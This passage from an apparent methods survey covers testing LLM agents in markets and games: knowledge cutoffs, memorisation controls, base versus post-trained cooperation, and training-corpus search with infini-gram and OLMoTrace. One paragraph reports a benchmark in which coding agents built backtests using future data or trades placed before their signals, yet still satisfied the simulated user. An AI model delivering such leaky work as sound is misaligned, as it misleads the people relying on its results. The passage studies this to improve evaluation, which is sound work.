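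The comparison is also weak evidence against anonymisation, because it sets anonymised runs from one period against 2025 runs that used real names. Models may differ in how well they trade without names even if none of them has memorised anything. A fairer comparison would hide the names in the 2025 runs too.

The result for instructions fits better with other work. Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to assume a given past date and answer as it would have then. The rate at which it claimed to know the outcome fell from 39 to 1 per cent, but its accuracy hardly changed. The instruction changed how the model described its answers but did not remove the knowledge behind them.

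Telling a model that it is an earlier date works even less well at suppressing indirect knowledge. *ViAdminShift* cites work by Gao and colleagues in which models without reasoning suppressed knowledge causally related to a later event in only about 19 per cent of cases. For example, an agent told that it is January 2020 may not mention a pandemic but still avoid airline shares. Tests of these instructions should include such cases. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) includes them as counterfactual questions, alongside direct questions about a changed fact.

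Changing the inputs is another way to test whether an agent relies on memory. If a headline is changed to report falling profits instead of rising ones and the agent makes the same trade, it probably wasn't relying on the headline. *Profit Mirage* introduces FactFin, a trading method built around counterfactual inputs, and reports that it earns better risk-adjusted returns than existing methods when tested outside the knowledge window. Those returns don't establish how much FactFin relied on memory inside the window.

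### Models with a fixed training date

The cleanest remedy is to use a point-in-time model, which is trained only on text written up to a chosen date. Recent families include ChronoGPT and DatedGPT, and TiMaGPT is an older one. If a model is trained only on text from before 2015, for example, researchers can test it on several years of later events without hiding names, because it was not trained on any accounts of them.

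Date-limited models would also allow a stronger comparison than using two sets of events. A researcher could test two versions of a model on the same events, one trained on text that ends before the events and the other on text that ends after them. Market conditions would be the same for both versions, so they could not explain a difference in results. However, the later version would have trained on other new text as well as the outcomes, and might be a better model overall.

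The three families of date-limited models are currently far less capable than mainstream models. Qian and colleagues tested all three on their dated questions and found accuracy near chance on both sides of the training cutoff, while GPT-5 scored 76 per cent. The date-limited models are small, and each can draw only on text that existed by its date. Models that can't pick out an inflation figure from their own training period are unlikely to manage a portfolio or a long negotiation.

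Near-chance accuracy also makes it hard to check whether a date-limited model's training data includes text from after its cutoff. A low score on later facts suggests that it doesn't only if the model does well on earlier facts, because otherwise the model may have failed for lack of ability. Until larger versions exist, date-limited models suit simple tasks such as scoring a headline. For agents that plan over many steps, researchers must use the cutoffs of ordinary models.

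### Later training, search tools and recognisable numbers

Post-training can teach a model facts from after its pretraining data ends, for instance through example answers written shortly before release. A probe that covers only one kind of fact may miss these, so at least some of its questions should resemble the study's own events. Researchers should also measure the cutoff again for each new version of the model.

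Live search defeats this design because an agent can look up the outcome instead of remembering it. In *FinCosmos*, Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked four coding agents to collect their own data from the web and build backtests that used no data from after a given date. Only 55 of 120 sessions passed the check on data dates, and 63 passed the check that trades came after the signals that prompted them. Some sessions may have failed because they delivered nothing to check. But of the 35 sessions that ended with a satisfied simulated user, 15 had used later data or made trades before their signals.

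A researcher's replay of past events can also leak future information to the agent. Wang tested a simple rule that buys a stock after good earnings headlines and bets against it after bad ones. The rule earned 32.0 basis points per trade when Wang matched headlines to prices by calendar date, but lost 6.7 when each headline appeared only after its minute of publication. Matching by date let the rule trade at the afternoon close on news from that evening. Such a leak helps the agent both before and after the model's knowledge cutoff, so it can hide a drop in performance after the cutoff that would otherwise reveal memorization.

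Planting deliberate leaks is a good way to test the safeguards. Wang replaced all data after a chosen day with random data and checked whether this changed what the agent had seen up to that day. The check caught all 48 planted leaks when the chosen days were days the agent traded, but when they were at fixed points in the period, it missed every one-day leak in the 2026 runs.

A model may be able to recover hidden names from the numbers. A scan of 4,830 prompts in Wang's earnings study found no leftover ticker, company name, year or date, but Wang accepts that a model might recognise a famous quarter from the market moves around it. Rescaling a price series preserves its shape, so a fall of a third in 23 trading days still points to early 2020. An unscaled volatility index would make the date even easier to identify.

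To check for this, the researcher can show the model each hidden prompt in a fresh conversation and ask it to pick the company and the month from a list of options, so that the chance rate is known. The researcher should then separately analyze the events the model identifies. If the benefit of names is larger among the events it fails to identify, recognition probably hid some of the effect of memory in the full sample.

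## Comparing base, fine-tuned and chat versions of one model

A training-stage comparison changes the model, while the controls described so far change the prompt or the events an agent faces. The researcher runs a base model and its post-trained versions in the same environment and looks for the stage at which a behaviour appears.

Let D₀ be the pretraining data and D₁ everything the developer added afterwards, including example responses and rewards. The study compares P(a | c, D₀) with P(a | c, D₀ + D₁). The models share an architecture and a pretraining run, so a difference between them comes from post-training, as long as both can handle the prompt. Huynh and colleagues attributed their stakes effect to alignment training without this comparison.

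Comparing the versions can't separate the effects of post-training's aims from the effects of its data. The example responses used in fine-tuning may include negotiations, moral advice or worked problems in game theory. A behaviour that first appears after fine-tuning may therefore come from exposure to such text rather than from rewards for being agreeable.

A base model's pretraining data may also include chat. Developers sometimes add instructions and answers to the last part of pretraining, and recent web text contains chatbot transcripts. If a base model cooperates as much as its chat version, it may have learned this from text that chatbots wrote. Checking this requires the pretraining data, which few developers release (OLMo's developer is an exception).

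### A prompt that every stage can answer

Since a base model only continues text, a prompt written for a chat model can make it look random or oddly stubborn. A fair comparison has seven steps:

1. Check the model card to confirm which base the post-trained version came from, since developers often release several.
2. Write the decision as a plain document that any stage can continue, with the rules, the history and a last line that stops just before the action, such as "Player A chooses option". Use it unchanged at every stage.
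3. Run the post-trained versions again in their own chat format, as a separate condition. This shows how much the plain format costs them.
4. Record the probability that the model gives to each legal action, and also sample actions in full episodes.
5. Rotate the labels and their order, so that each label stands for cooperation half the time and comes first half the time.
6. Report the share of invalid answers at each stage. If the software allows only legal answers, report how much probability they had before it removed the rest.
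7. Include a check game in which one option is better for everyone, whatever the others do. A model that picks it half the time isn't reading the payoffs.

Step 4 requires both the model's relative preference between the two labels and the total probability it gives them. If a model gives label J a probability of 0.03 and label F 0.01, it prefers J by 75 to 25, but 96 per cent of the time it would write something else. The 75 per cent is therefore a poor guide to how it would play a game.

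This problem affects *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026). Lekeas and Stamatopoulos measured the probabilities of "Cooperate" and "Defect" as Llama-3-8B's next word and rescaled them to add up to 1. Their prompt asked the model to think step by step before answering. But when they let the chat version continue the text, it wrote "Please respond with your answer", so neither action was its most likely next word.

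In their other experiments, three larger chat models cooperated in 89 to 100 per cent of rounds of an unnamed prisoner's dilemma when the moves were labelled "Cooperate" and "Defect", but in only 36 to 52 per cent when the labels alone were changed to "Circle" and "Square". *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reduced this problem by drawing one of six neutral letter pairs for each trial and randomising the order of the options.

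### Three stages in seven lineages

*COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, October 2026) is the largest comparison of this kind. It tested three checkpoints from each of seven lineages of open-weight models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters: the base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and a later version, called Aligned in the paper, trained with preferences or rewards. The 21 checkpoints played seven games under 84 payoff settings.

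Copies of one checkpoint played a repeated game against each other for 200 rounds, with five runs per setting. The prompt gave the chance of another round as 99 per cent and included an instruction to seek a high long-run score. Each agent saw either the last two rounds or the last forty. It wrote a short rationale and then picked a labelled action.

These are the average cooperation rates with forty visible rounds:

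| Game | Cooperative choice | Base | SFT | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Contribute to a shared pool | 58% | 38% | 37% |
| Common pool | Take less of a shared resource | 65% | 31% | 23% |
| Donation | Pay so that two others gain | 54% | 14% | 10% |
| Volunteer | Pay for a benefit that everyone gets | 76% | 47% | 40% |
| Assurance | Join a project that needs enough members | 87% | 76% | 78% |

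Base also cooperated most in the sixth game, a trust game with one investor and two trustees. In the seventh, the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each claim a sum, and the one who claims less gets a bonus at the other's expense. Both do better if both claim a lot. The post-trained versions claimed more, with SFT at 67 and Aligned at 62 on a scale from 0 to 100, against about 40 for Base.

For their main result, Liu and colleagues compared cooperation when agents could see forty past rounds with cooperation when they could see two, averaged over the six games with two options. The longer history lowered cooperation by 1.2 points at Base, 8.1 at SFT and 10.9 at Aligned. They conclude that post-training amplifies a "memory curse", their term for agents cooperating less when they can see more of the past. Most of the average increase in this effect was already present at SFT.

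The post-trained versions declined in all seven lineages, so the decline itself is fairly secure for models like these. The evidence that it exceeds Base's is weaker. It did so in six of seven lineages, and if either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur with probability

2 × (7 + 1) / 2⁷ = 0.125.

This two-sided sign test ignores the size of the differences. A t interval takes size into account. For SFT minus Base, the interval runs from about −13.7 to −0.2 points, which only just excludes zero, and for Aligned minus Base it runs from −16.7 to −2.9. The sign test and the t intervals treat the lineages as independent, but Ai2 post-trained two of them and Hugging Face post-trained another two.

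The SmolLM2 comparison is also imperfect because the SFT version was trained from a base with a longer context than the base Liu and colleagues tested. The difference between the Base and SFT results may therefore include the effect of the extra pretraining that extended the context.

### Why the base models barely respond

Base models also responded less to payoffs. In the public-goods game, each contributed point returns between 0.4 and 0.8 points to every player, depending on the setting. Lowering the return from 0.8 to 0.4 reduced contributions by about 3 points in base models and 10 points in SFT models.

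A flat response like this could come from a strong cooperative prior that outweighs the payoffs, or from a model that doesn't use the payoffs and chooses almost at random or by label. Rotated labels, invalid-answer rates or a random-choice baseline would help distinguish these explanations, but Liu and colleagues report none of them. Their appendices do give results for each lineage, which settle part of the question. The first three numeric columns below show Base cooperation rates with forty visible rounds, and the last three show the changes from two rounds to forty, in percentage points.

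| Base model | Public goods | Donation | Assurance | Change at Base | Change at SFT | Change at Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 0.0 | −16.1 | −18.1 |
| DeepSeekMath | 99% | 96% | 99% | +0.9 | −5.6 | −9.7 |
| Llama-3.1 | 98% | 89% | 99% | +1.4 | −6.0 | −12.9 |
| Mistral | 48% | 48% | 73% | +1.3 | −2.4 | −4.4 |
| InternLM2 | 37% | 42% | 41% | −7.6 | −2.3 | −2.8 |
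| OLMo-3 | 10% | 2% | 96% | +1.7 | −13.5 | −8.9 |
| Qwen3 | 15% | 1% | 100% | −6.0 | −10.9 | −19.7 |

These models differ too much for the average Base rate of 58 per cent in the public-goods game to describe any of them. OLMo-3 and Qwen3 seem to choose according to the payoffs. They almost never donate in the donation game, where giving always lowers the player's own payoff, and they nearly always join in the assurance game, where joining raises it if the others join too. Mistral and InternLM2 stay near the middle in most games and hardly react to payoffs, as a model choosing nearly at random would.

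SmolLM2, DeepSeekMath and Llama-3.1 are the ambiguous cases. They clearly weren't choosing at random, but a fixed preference for a label or a position would also produce rates near 100 per cent. SmolLM2's play in the Traveler's Dilemma makes such a preference more likely. It cooperated over 99 per cent of the time in the other symmetric games, but its average claim in this one was only 4 out of 100, close to the least cooperative choice available. A cooperative disposition doesn't explain that low average, but a habit of picking the first option would if the prompts listed cooperation first in the other games and the lowest claim first in this one. Liu and colleagues don't report the order of the options.

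The sampling settings can also turn a mild lean into a rate near 100 per cent. The study used a temperature of 0.7, which sharpens preferences, and a top-p of 0.8, which drops less likely tokens once the likelier ones reach a total probability of 0.8. Suppose a model is choosing between two labels and gives one of them probability p. If the software applies the temperature first, as is usual, the other label drops out when

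(p / (1 − p))^(1/0.7) ≥ 4, that is, when p is at least about 0.73.

If the more probable label is always taken as the model's choice, a base model that gave one label a probability of 73% and the other 27% at every decision would choose the first every time, so the raw probabilities are worth reporting.

One result suggests that something besides incentives affected how often some models cooperated. In the common-pool game, the advantage of taking more rises steadily across four settings. Base DeepSeekMath cooperated 98, 83, 84 and 98 per cent of the time, and its Aligned version 9, 37, 34 and 9 per cent. If the models were responding only to the incentive, their cooperation rates should not reverse direction like this. The two middle settings were not in the study's original grid, so one possible cause is a difference in how the researchers ran them.

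The ambiguous lineages have a large effect on the averages. In the public-goods game, SFT versions contributed about 20 points less than Base overall. They contributed about 62 points less in the three lineages that started near 100 per cent, but about 11 points more in the other four. The common-pool game is less sensitive, since the average still falls by about 18 points in those four lineages.

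The memory result is also hard to interpret in the three lineages, because a model that gives the same answer to every prompt can't show an effect of history. The clearest evidence comes from OLMo-3 and Qwen3, whose base models respond to the games. In both lineages, the longer history reduced cooperation more after post-training. These results support Liu and colleagues' conclusion, but in two lineages instead of seven.

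The choice of final checkpoint also affects the result. Liu and colleagues tested the Qwen3 lineage at seven stages of Nvidia's training, using a slightly different set of payoffs. The decline with longer history was 6.4 points at Base, 10.6 after SFT and 19.9 after training on human preferences, the stage they count as Aligned. It then shrank to 11.7 after training to follow instructions and 10.4 in the final release. A study that compared Base only with the final release would have found an extra decline of about 4 points, whereas the comparison with the Aligned stage gives about 13.

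### Playing itself and reading the same record

When copies of a checkpoint play each other, changing the stage changes the player, its partners and the history they produce together. This can magnify a small difference. Suppose each of two players cooperates with probability a after the other cooperated and b after the other defected. Over a long game, the cooperation rate settles at

b / (1 − a + b).

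With a = 0.95 and b = 0.05, the group cooperates 50 per cent of the time. If post-training makes players 5 points less likely to return cooperation, lowering a to 0.90, and leaves b unchanged, the group's cooperation rate falls 17 points to 33 per cent.

Self-play is the right test for anyone planning to deploy a group of identical agents. To learn how post-training changed a single agent's response, the researcher should give every checkpoint the same past record and ask for one decision. Liu and colleagues ran two tests of this kind.

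The first gave all 21 checkpoints scripted histories, such as one in which everyone cooperates for 20 rounds and then only the agent does. Half the prompts described the current round as the last. The others gave a 99 per cent chance of another round, stated that actions would be visible in future rounds, and asked for a high long-run score. In the common-pool game, the prompts about future rounds raised cooperation by 6 points at Base, 14 at SFT and 25 at Aligned. In the public-goods game, the effects were −0.1, +2.5 and −3.9 points. Post-training seems to have made the models more responsive to prompts about future rounds in the common-pool game, but there is no general pattern.

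The second test either showed or hid real records from earlier public-goods games. When the game might continue, seeing the record lowered contributions by 16 points in the SFT version and 22 in the Aligned version. In a last round, it lowered them by 16 and 12 points. Contributing in a last round always costs the player money, whatever happened before, so an agent that only maximised its own payoff would have ignored the record. These agents may have been reciprocating past behaviour out of habit.

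Neither test settles the main claim about memory. The second left out the base models. The first included them and varied the history from 0 to 40 rounds, but the published results average over all the lengths. Reporting the 2-round and 40-round results separately for each stage would show whether the amplification persists when every checkpoint is given the same history.

The ranking of training stages by cooperation can reverse between one-shot decisions and repeated play. In the volunteer game, Aligned versions cooperated 2.7 points more than SFT versions in one-shot decisions but 7.3 points less in repeated play. The shift was in the same direction in all seven lineages. Testing only one-shot decisions would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about repeated play.

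### Does preference training make models cooperate?

Affonso tested 25 commercial and open-weight models on 38 games. The models were similar at coordination and competition, but their cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso attributes the shared competence to similar pretraining data and the differences in cooperation to each developer's alignment methods, mainly training on human preferences. Jeong (2026), in *M-CARE*, also lists cooperation among the effects of preference training for helpfulness, but does not test this.

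All of Affonso's models had been through post-training, so the study provides no evidence of how they behaved before it. Developers also differ in their pretraining data and model sizes. The rates vary widely even among models from the same developer, from 8 to 57 per cent at Google, and from 39 per cent for Anthropic's small models to about 70 per cent for its larger ones. Differences in alignment methods between models could explain this, but so could size or pretraining. Affonso acknowledges that observational data can't identify the mechanism behind the consistency of Anthropic's models.

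In an April 2026 study, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found the opposite order in the base and chat versions of Llama-3-8B. They used the logit lens, which converts a model's internal state after each layer into next-word probabilities, as if processing stopped there. In the base version, the probability of "Cooperate" over "Defect" passed 60 per cent by layer 13, peaked near 99 per cent around layer 27 and stayed high to the end. The chat version had a similar peak, but its last layer lowered the probability to 39 per cent. They conclude that the cooperative tendency comes from pretraining and that instruction tuning restrains it.

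This evidence is suggestive but weak. The base model never played a game, and the figures are the rescaled probabilities described above. "Cooperate" was also the first option in the prompt. The comparison comes from an earlier version of the experiment, in which the researchers hadn't fixed the prompts in advance. When they repeated the chat model's measurement with fixed prompts, its peak rose from about 80 to 95 per cent.

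The labels could even reverse the result. The chat version of Llama-3-8B cooperated in 2 per cent of rounds in the named prisoner's dilemma, but in 72 per cent in an unnamed version with rescaled payoffs and neutral labels. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos don't report testing the base model on the unnamed version, so nobody knows whether the base or chat model would cooperate more in it.

This study and the averages from Liu and colleagues both make it unlikely that preference training is the only source of cooperative answers. They don't establish that pretraining produces a cooperative disposition, because the most cooperative base models are also the ones whose answers look most like a preference for a label.

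Comparing SFT with Aligned versions avoids some of these problems, since both can follow instructions. In one-shot public-goods decisions, the Aligned versions contributed 8.6 points more on average (95 per cent interval about 2 to 15). That fits Affonso's suggestion, but the other games show no clear difference. With a long history, contributions rose from 54 per cent in the SFT version to 89 per cent in the Aligned version of the Mistral lineage, whose last stage used preferences. They fell from 36 to 4 per cent in DeepSeekMath, whose last stage was reinforcement learning. "Post-training" is too broad a category to have one effect on cooperation, so a study should name the stage and the method it tested.

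### Swapping the instruction data

A released lineage has only one base model and one sequence of post-training, so researchers can't tell whether another base model would have responded to the same training in the same way. Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, addressed this with a design they call cross-tuning. They took two base models and two sets of instruction data that had led to different patterns of cognitive bias, and swapped the data between the models. They also repeated the fine-tuning with different random seeds to measure how much a bias varies by chance.

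One study measured more than 30 biases in language models. Models with the same base had more similar patterns of bias than models that shared only their instruction data, and random seeds added some variation. The study concluded that the biases are shaped mainly by pretraining and that fine-tuning modifies them.

The same design would work for cooperation. With invented rates, the results might look like this:

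| | Instruction data 1 | Instruction data 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base A | 62% | 55% |
| Base B | 38% | 33% |

The effect of the base is the difference between the row averages, 58.5 − 35.5 = 23 points. The effect of the data is the difference between the column averages, 50 − 44 = 6 points. If runs that differ only in their seed have a standard deviation of 4 points, three seeds per cell give each effect a standard error of about 2.3. The effect of the base would then be clear, and the effect of the data barely distinguishable from zero. With one seed per cell, the researcher could not measure the variation between seeds and so could not tell how certain either effect was.

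Cross-tuning is a limited test of where a behavior comes from. Two base models usually differ in architecture, size and training method as well as data, so an effect of the base model may not come from its training text. Fine-tuning can also have a large effect even when the choice of instruction data has a small one. If both instruction sets teach the model to be helpful and polite, they may change cooperation by the same large amount, which a comparison between them would miss. Adding the two untuned base models to the comparison would reveal this change, provided they can answer the prompt.

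### Base models as simulated people

Which stage to use also depends on what the agent represents. A company testing its purchasing agent needs the version it will deploy. A researcher who wants to simulate people may have reason to use the base model.

Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*, argue that pretraining gives a model the voices of a vast range of speakers, and that post-training reduces them to that of one helpful assistant. They report that post-trained models predict human-written Reddit text much worse than base models of the same size, with perplexity typically 50 to 100 per cent higher. They also cite evidence that personas written by chat models lack hardship and negative experiences.

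The researchers first interview a base model with questions from a real oral-history project, which produces a long life story. They match the resulting personas to participants in earlier experiments by age, party and other traits, then give the personas the same instructions those participants received. In one game, a player divides money with a stranger who supports either the same party or the rival one, and the researchers measure how much more the player gives to their own side.

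In an experiment from 2014, the gap among human participants averaged 0.67 dollars. Simulations with the base version of Mistral-Small produced a gap of 0.33 with the life stories alone, and 0.72 after the researchers also told the model the year and filtered out inconsistent answers. For an experiment from 2019, the human gap was 2.40, and the simulated gap was 1.14 before those two changes and 2.38 after them.

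These results show that careful prompting can bring a base model close to the human averages, but they don't show that a base model does better than a chat model in these games, because the published comparisons are between ways of prompting. A chat model's poorer prediction of Reddit posts doesn't establish that its choices about money are less human. Liu and colleagues mention research in which aligned models predicted human choices better in one-shot and first-round settings. Moon and colleagues used a chat model for some of the filtering in their method, so their simulations partly depended on post-training.

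The close match could also reflect a training-data confound, since the human studies came out years before Mistral-Small and their findings may be in its training data. Moon and colleagues tried every combination of year, instructions and participants, and found that the instructions mattered most. Switching to the wording of the 2019 study widened the gap by 1.18, while changing the year widened it by 0.40. They take this as evidence that differences in wording explain much of the disagreement between the human studies. But a model that had learned the published results could produce the same pattern, because the wording identifies the study. Paraphrasing the instructions while keeping their emphasis would help distinguish these explanations, and running the chat version on the same personas would test the case for using a base model.

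## Searching the training corpus of open-data models

Moon and colleagues can't check whether Mistral-Small's training data included the human experiments it was simulating, because the developer has not released it. With an open-data model, a researcher can search the training text for a game's rules, a published solution or the test prompt itself. The search can show whether the model was exposed to this material, but not whether the material influenced its output.

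### What developers release

Open-weight models, such as Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, come with their final weights, so anyone can run them or train them further. Open-data models also come with their training corpus. The fullest releases add the training code and checkpoints from every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) calls this whole package the "model flow".

EleutherAI's Pythia is the oldest suite in the table below. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues designed it for research on training, so models of every size were trained on the same text in the same order (*Pythia*, 2023). The OLMo models come from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which released a suite of smaller models in November 2026, announced in *Introducing Olmicro*. Apertus is a Swiss model family. *Represented but misread* (2026) studied it alongside OLMo because the training data is known and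 the developers released a checkpoint after each stage of post-training.

| Family | Parameters | Training data | Checkpoints | Post-trained versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (2023) | Eight sizes, 70 million to 12 billion | 300 billion tokens from the Pile, a collection of English text; a second set of models used a deduplicated copy | 154 per model | None |
| OLMo 3 (2025) | 7 and 32 billion | Dolma 3: up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of mid-training and 50 or 100 billion of long-context training; Dolci for post-training | Throughout training and at the end of each stage | Think, Instruct and RL-Zero |
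| Olmicro (2026) | Five sizes, 275 million to 2.7 billion | 423 billion to 5.07 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion each of mid-training and long-context training | 1,707 across the suite | None in the suite |
| Apertus 1.5 8B (2026) | 8 billion | Open | After each stage of post-training | SFT, reinforcement learning, preference training and a final alignment stage |

Mid-training is a shorter stage of training on selected text after the main pretraining run. In OLMo 3, this text deliberately includes instructions and examples of step-by-step reasoning, so a researcher who wants a base model without that training should use the checkpoint from the end of pretraining.

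Most agent studies will need a model like OLMo 3. Ai2 points out that Pythia's largest model scores around chance on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, and can process only 2,048 tokens at a time. That may be too few for the rules and history of a long game.

The released text can also differ from the text a model read. Ai2 publishes both a pool of 9 trillion pretraining tokens and the mix it drew from that pool. Counts should come from the mix, because it can repeat some documents and leave out others. The standard Pile has 334 billion tokens, and the Pythia models trained on it read about 300 billion, so they may have missed about a tenth of the text. Biderman and colleagues provide a tool that rebuilds each training batch, which allows an exact count.

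### Counting a phrase with infini-gram

Infini-gram, a search engine for training corpora, indexes the text in advance because scanning trillions of tokens for every query would be far too slow. It treats the text from each position to the end of the corpus as a string, called a suffix, and sorts these suffixes alphabetically. The list of their starting positions is called a suffix array.

Take a corpus that consists of one line, "tit for tat meets tit for tat", with its words numbered from 0 to 6:

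| Row | Starting position | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | for tat |
| 2 | 1 | for tat meets tit for tat |
| 3 | 3 | meets tit for tat |
| 4 | 6 | tat |
| 5 | 2 | tat meets tit for tat |
| 6 | 4 | tit for tat |
| 7 | 0 | tit for tat meets tit for tat |

All occurrences of a phrase are now in adjacent rows. To count "tit for tat", the engine finds the first row that begins with it, row 6, and the first row after the last match, which would be row 8. The count is 8 − 6 = 2, and the starting positions show where the matches are.

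The real index uses tokens instead of words, but the search is the same. Each comparison halves the remaining list, so finding each end of the block in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens takes about log₂(1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 40 comparisons. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of under 20 milliseconds per count on a corpus of that size, however long or common the phrase.

The main requirement is storage. The index takes 7 bytes per token, or about 41 terabytes for OLMo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens. Liu, Min and colleagues host a public search page for four corpora, including the Pile and an early version of Dolma, so a study of Pythia, which was trained on the Pile, doesn't need its own index.

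The index has to match the model's training data, and similar names make this easy to get wrong. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) used a public index of Dolma v1.7 to study OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. But Ai2 lists a different pretraining set, olmo-mix-1124, for the 32-billion version. If the smaller versions also used that set, the older index only approximates their training data.

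### Tracing an output with OLMoTrace

Infini-gram needs a phrase to look for. OLMoTrace, which runs on an extended version of it, starts from a model's response and finds the phrases itself. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe five steps:

1. Find the longest stretches of the response that appear word for word in the training data. A stretch can't continue past a full stop or a line break, and it can't begin or end in the middle of a word.
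2. Keep the most distinctive stretches, up to about one for every 20 tokens of the response.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents that contain each stretch.
4. Merge overlapping stretches and repeated documents.
5. Rank the documents by how well their words match the prompt and response, using a standard search formula called BM25.

The first step needs just one lookup for each starting point in the response, even though a response of 458 tokens (the average in their test) contains over 100,000 possible stretches. This works because the list is sorted, so the longest match for any string is always in one of the two rows next to where the string would go. Suppose the response contains "tit for tat wins", which is not in the one-line corpus above. In alphabetical order it would come just after row 7, which shares its first three words.

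In the second step, OLMoTrace multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest products. A stretch of three tokens that each make up a thousandth of the corpus scores 10⁻⁹. A stretch of six tokens that each make up a tenth scores 10⁻⁶, so the shorter stretch counts as more distinctive. Liu, Blanton and colleagues found that choosing by length alone brought up documents that were less relevant.

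The compute-heavy steps of searching 4.6 trillion tokens from every stage of training took an average of 4.46 seconds per response. Researchers still need to read the results, since the retrieved documents are not always highly relevant. When GPT-4o rated their relevance on a scale from 0 to 3, the first document averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50.

An agent's move is usually too short to trace, especially if it is a label such as "L". The researcher can trace the agent's rationale instead, after removing any text the agent copied from the prompt. Matches may show where the rationale's wording came from, but the agent may have chosen its move for other reasons.

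### A procedure for an agent study

Suppose an OLMo 3 agent cooperates in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and a researcher wants to know what related text was in its training data.

1. Obtain or build an index of the exact data for each training stage and keep the counts separate.
2. List distinctive strings for four things: the rules, known solutions, the stock plots that the scenario resembles, and the test prompt. Write the list before looking at any counts.
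3. Count exact matches, including variants in spelling, capitals and punctuation. "Tit for tat", "tit-for-tat" and "TFT" need separate searches.
4. For each string, write several control phrases of similar length and with equally common words, but with no connection to the environment. Count those too.
5. Search for paraphrases with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Include some paraphrases written for the purpose, to check that the search finds them.
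6. Draw a random sample of matches and read enough of each document to classify it. Two readers should do this separately, without knowing which strings are controls.
7. Report the number of matches, the number of distinct documents and the share that is relevant. A thousand copies of one page are a different kind of exposure from a thousand separate discussions.

Searches for a test prompt should use long strings. Liu, Min and colleagues compared human-written test documents with 360 billion tokens of the Pile, from which they had removed documents that overlapped too much with the test documents. For at least half the positions in the test documents, the preceding six tokens appeared in the corpus in the same order. A six-token match is therefore weak evidence that a particular prompt leaked. Short phrases are still useful for finding discussions of a topic, provided someone reads the results.

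Infini-gram can return documents that contain several phrases at once, which makes some exposure easier to find. A search for "prisoner", "defect" and a particular payoff list will find many worked examples whose exact wording the researcher couldn't have guessed.

Embedding every pretraining document takes too much compute for most studies, but Ai2 also releases a 150-billion-token sample of the OLMo 3 mix, about one fortieth of the full data. If a search finds no relevant documents in the sample, the usual 95 per cent upper limit is about 3 relevant documents in the sample, or 3 × 40 = 120 in the full mix. This calculation assumes that the sample is random and the search misses nothing, so the real upper limit is at least 120. Post-training data is often small enough to embed in full. OLMo 2 32B has 1.7 million post-training documents, compared with about 3 billion for pretraining.

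The numbers in this example are invented:

| String | Exact matches | Relevant among 100 read | Estimated relevant matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| "both players defect" (rules) | 4,200 | 62 | 2,604 |
| "defect in the last round" (solution) | 380 | 81 | 308 |
| "his partner took the money" (stock plot) | 1,900 | 24 | 456 |
| A 20-word sentence from the test prompt | 0 | – | 0 |
| "both players abstain" (control for the rules) | 650 | 2 | 13 |

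An estimated 2,604 of the matches in the first row are relevant (4,200 × 0.62). With 100 documents read, the 95 per cent interval for the relevant share runs from about 52 to 71 per cent, or between 2,200 and 3,000 matches. The control phrase rarely leads to a description of the game, so the model's exposure to the rules is not an artefact of common wording. The stock plot needs its own control phrase, because its count is weak evidence without one. The prompt search found no verbatim copy of one sentence, but it did not check for paraphrases or cover the rest of the prompt.

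None of these counts explains the cooperation. A researcher could repeat the search for twenty games and test whether the agent picks the textbook move more often in games with more relevant text. Famous games also tend to be simple, so the comparison should control for difficulty, for example by measuring how often a small search program finds the best move. The researcher could also rename each game. If exposure helps because the agent recognizes the game, new names should reduce textbook play most in the games with the highest counts.

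### Training data and what models choose

The best recent evidence on where a model's choice forms comes from brand recommendations. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) compared the brands that 102 models name with the brands they recommend, and found that the answers differed in 26 of 42 categories. For example, models name Nike when asked for a running shoe brand but choose Brooks when asked to recommend one.

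Parikh traced the brand recommendations through three open training pipelines. Pretraining had already associated the recommended brand with advice, and supervised fine-tuning changed the choice little. Preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, shifted the choice by 11 to 24 points in all three pipelines, even though the preference data contained almost no brands.

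A simple corpus search would have missed both effects. Counting brand names measures how famous each brand is, which matches the brands that models name more closely than the brands they recommend. A search has to count how often each option appears in text that resembles the agent's prompt, such as buying advice. Searching the preference data for brands would have suggested that preference training couldn't matter. Parikh suspects that the models that judged the answers passed on their own preferences, but this is untested.

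Evidence from counts alone is weaker. *Can Large Language Models Understand Preferences in Personalized Recommendation?* (2025) found that models generally did better in shopping domains where item names appear more often in Dolma. But the study covered only four domains, which differ in many ways besides frequency, and it used Dolma as a substitute for the models' undisclosed training data. The corpus and model are better matched in *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025), which mainly tests OLMo 2 and links the frequency of names in Dolma to differences in how models answer logically equivalent questions.

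All three studies measure single answers. There seems to be no comparable study that relates corpus counts or checkpoint timing to an agent's moves over a whole episode. (Riedl's work on social reasoning in OLMo 3, *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (2026), uses gradient-based attribution instead of text search.)

### Before and after a document

Checkpoints allow a stronger test than counting, because researchers can compare the model shortly before and shortly after it was trained on a particular text. Pythia is well suited to this because each training step covers 2,097,152 tokens, Biderman and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, and their tool shows what was in each batch.

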